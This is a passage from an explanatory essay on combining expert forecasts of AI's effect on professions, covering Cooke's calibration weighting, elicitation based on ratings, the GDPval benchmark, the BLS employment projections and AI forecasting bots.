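When experts disagree, a forecaster can give more weight to those who have been right before. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke describes a way to do this, which he calls the classical model. Each expert answers the questions that matter along with some test questions whose answers the researchers know or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a low estimate that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high estimate that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

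The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score measures how closely the results match those shares. For each interval, let s be the share of the N test questions whose true answers fell in it, and p the share that should have. Adding up s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals and multiplying by 2N gives a number that is small when the match is close. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a number at least that large by chance.

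Narrower ranges get a higher information score. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and researchers can set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight. In this invented example, three experts each answer ten test questions.

| Expert | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 80% |
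| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 20% |

B gives the most precise answers but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges. C's ranges contain every true answer but are so wide that they provide little information. A high information score can't make up for bad calibration, because the calibration score can fall by a factor of hundreds, while the information score rarely varies nearly as much.

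Overconfident experts are common. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, when some experts say they are 90% sure that a value lies in a range, it does so less than 10% of the time. Cooke's classical model gives experts more weight if they do well on test questions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the model. They calculated the weights from most of the test questions and checked the combined forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts did better than a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. However, the forecasts were scored on calibration multiplied by information (how narrow their ranges were), the same measure that sets the weights. The weighted forecasts scored higher because they were more precise, although they were somewhat less well calibrated than the plain averages.

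The weights can also depend heavily on a few answers. If two more of A's ten answers had fallen outside the ranges, one on each side, A's calibration would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.10, and C would have had two-thirds of the weight.

The main obstacle to using this method for AI's impact is a lack of test questions that resemble the real ones and have answers the experts don't already know. There are decades of data on river levels and equipment failures, but there are few settled results on how AI affects a profession, and people who follow the subject have read about most of them. METR's trial would have been a good test question before METR published it. It might still not have helped researchers decide whom to trust, because all three groups that made forecasts missed the answer by a wide margin.

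Each expert should also get separate weights for the AI side (c) and the field side (s, a and d), because a radiologist may know how many hospitals use AI and have no idea what next year's models will do. Researchers could calculate these weights by setting separate test questions for each side. Suitable questions already exist for the field side, such as what share of radiology departments the next survey will find using AI. On the AI side, though, someone who judged one generation of models well may misjudge the next.

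### Asking experts only what they can judge

Morgan, one of the briefing study's four researchers, argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that on some topics no expert knows enough to make an informed prediction. The future cost of a technology may be one of these topics. Sievert and colleagues (2024) therefore had engineers rate features they could see for themselves, such as how complex the technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customised, instead of predicting its cost. The researchers then looked at how quickly costs had fallen for earlier technologies with similar ratings.

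Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, used the same approach for geothermal power plants, which run on underground heat. They measured costs by the experience rate, the percentage by which a technology gets cheaper each time the total amount built doubles. One estimate for solar panels is 34%, which means three doublings cut the cost by about 70%. Data on 206 conventional geothermal plants gave a rate of −20%, so these plants became about a fifth more expensive with each doubling. The estimate is uncertain, but costs rise with each doubling across the whole plausible range, from −41% to −3%.

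The International Energy Agency had asked experts to forecast the cost directly, and in 2024 projected a fall of up to 80% by 2035. That projection is partly about newer designs that don't depend on natural hot water. Mueller and colleagues had experts rate those designs and concluded that their costs were also unlikely to fall quickly worldwide. Nobody will know who was right until the 2030s. But Mueller and colleagues' 51 interviews with people in the industry show why a field expert's description can be more useful than the same person's forecast. The interviewees explained that the best sites are already in use, that rock differs from place to place, that rules vary even between towns, and that a drilling crew needs about two years to work well together. For all these reasons, building one plant teaches people little about building the next one somewhere else.

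Mueller and colleagues also report that ranges from this kind of exercise overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. That is encouraging, though a wide enough range will overlap with almost any actual cost.

A similar method might work for AI adoption. Radiologists or lawyers could rate how much their work varies between workplaces, how quickly anyone notices a mistake, and whether someone has to sign for the result. Researchers would then look up how fast earlier software spread through work with similar ratings. For instance, about a decade after computer-aided detection was approved, doctors were using it on roughly three-quarters of American mammograms. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, compared their ratings of occupations only with their own opinions about which jobs a computer could do.

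The method needs a large set of past cases rated in the same way, and nobody seems to have built one for professional work. It also assumes that AI will spread like older technologies with the same ratings. People who think AI is a different kind of technology would reject that assumption, and the ratings can't show whether they are right.

### Putting practitioners in the measurement

Field experts can also help measure AI's performance instead of forecasting it. For GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks from their own work and supplied finished examples. Other members of the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work as good as the human's or better in just under half of the comparisons.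 By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%.

This is a big advance on having AI experts guess which tasks a machine can do, but 71% isn't the share of the work that AI can take over. Suppose an office needs 100 reports that take a person seven hours each, and the AI writes 70 of them well. The office doesn't know which 70, so someone spends an hour checking each report and rewrites the 30 bad ones. That takes 310 hours instead of 700, a saving of 56%. If checking took three hours per report, the saving would be 27%.

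GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the AI gets one attempt. In a job, a person often has to work out what the client wants, ask for missing documents and revise the work after comments. GDPval also mainly covers computer work. It doesn't measure how many workplaces will use the AI or how demand will change, so it helps only with c in the formula for human hours.

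*Incorporating AI Impacts in BLS Employment Projections* (2025) presents case studies of how economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics allowed for AI in their employment projections for 2023 to 2033. They considered what people in an occupation do, which of those tasks AI might speed up, and what else affects demand for the work. They projected that the number of lawyers would grow by about 5% and the number of paralegals by only about 1%, because AI could do more of a paralegal's work than of a lawyer's. For software developers they projected growth of about 18%, because businesses would want more software.

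The Bureau's economists know a lot about demand and about how occupations have changed, but they don't work in those occupations. They also assume that technology changes employment gradually, as it usually has. Each projection is a single number, without a probability or a statement of what AI will be able to do by 2033. So if employment of software developers falls, nobody will be able to tell whether the Bureau misjudged AI or the software business.

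The two approaches could make up for each other's weaknesses. The Bureau could publish projections for each occupation under several levels of AI ability, which practitioners would define with tasks like GDPval's. AI experts would then estimate how likely each level is, and anyone could combine the projections and probabilities as in the growth example above. The Bureau's present projections are hard to update because they mix views about AI with views about the occupation. If these were separate, the release of a better model would change the probabilities, and the rest could stay the same.

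### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system has read about both radiology and machine learning, so it might seem to solve the problem of combining knowledge of the two. On general questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

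Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for questions about AI's effect on particular fields. Good results on elections and share prices may not carry over to these questions, because those usually have a long record of similar events. AI systems also learn from what people have written, so they may repeat a mistake that most writers make. In 2016, a system trained on press coverage of Hinton's forecast might well have made the same forecast, unless it gave more weight to the less famous studies of how radiologists spend their time.

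AI could help with the shortage of test questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to have AI write forecasting questions and later determine the answers. One of its prompts has an AI agent research smaller questions before giving a probability, much as a forecaster would estimate AI's ability and its adoption separately. A system like this could produce hundreds of short-term questions about AI in hospitals, courts and laboratories. Field experts, AI experts, superforecasters and AI systems could all answer them and be scored within months. Someone who knows each field would still have to check that the questions cover something that matters there.
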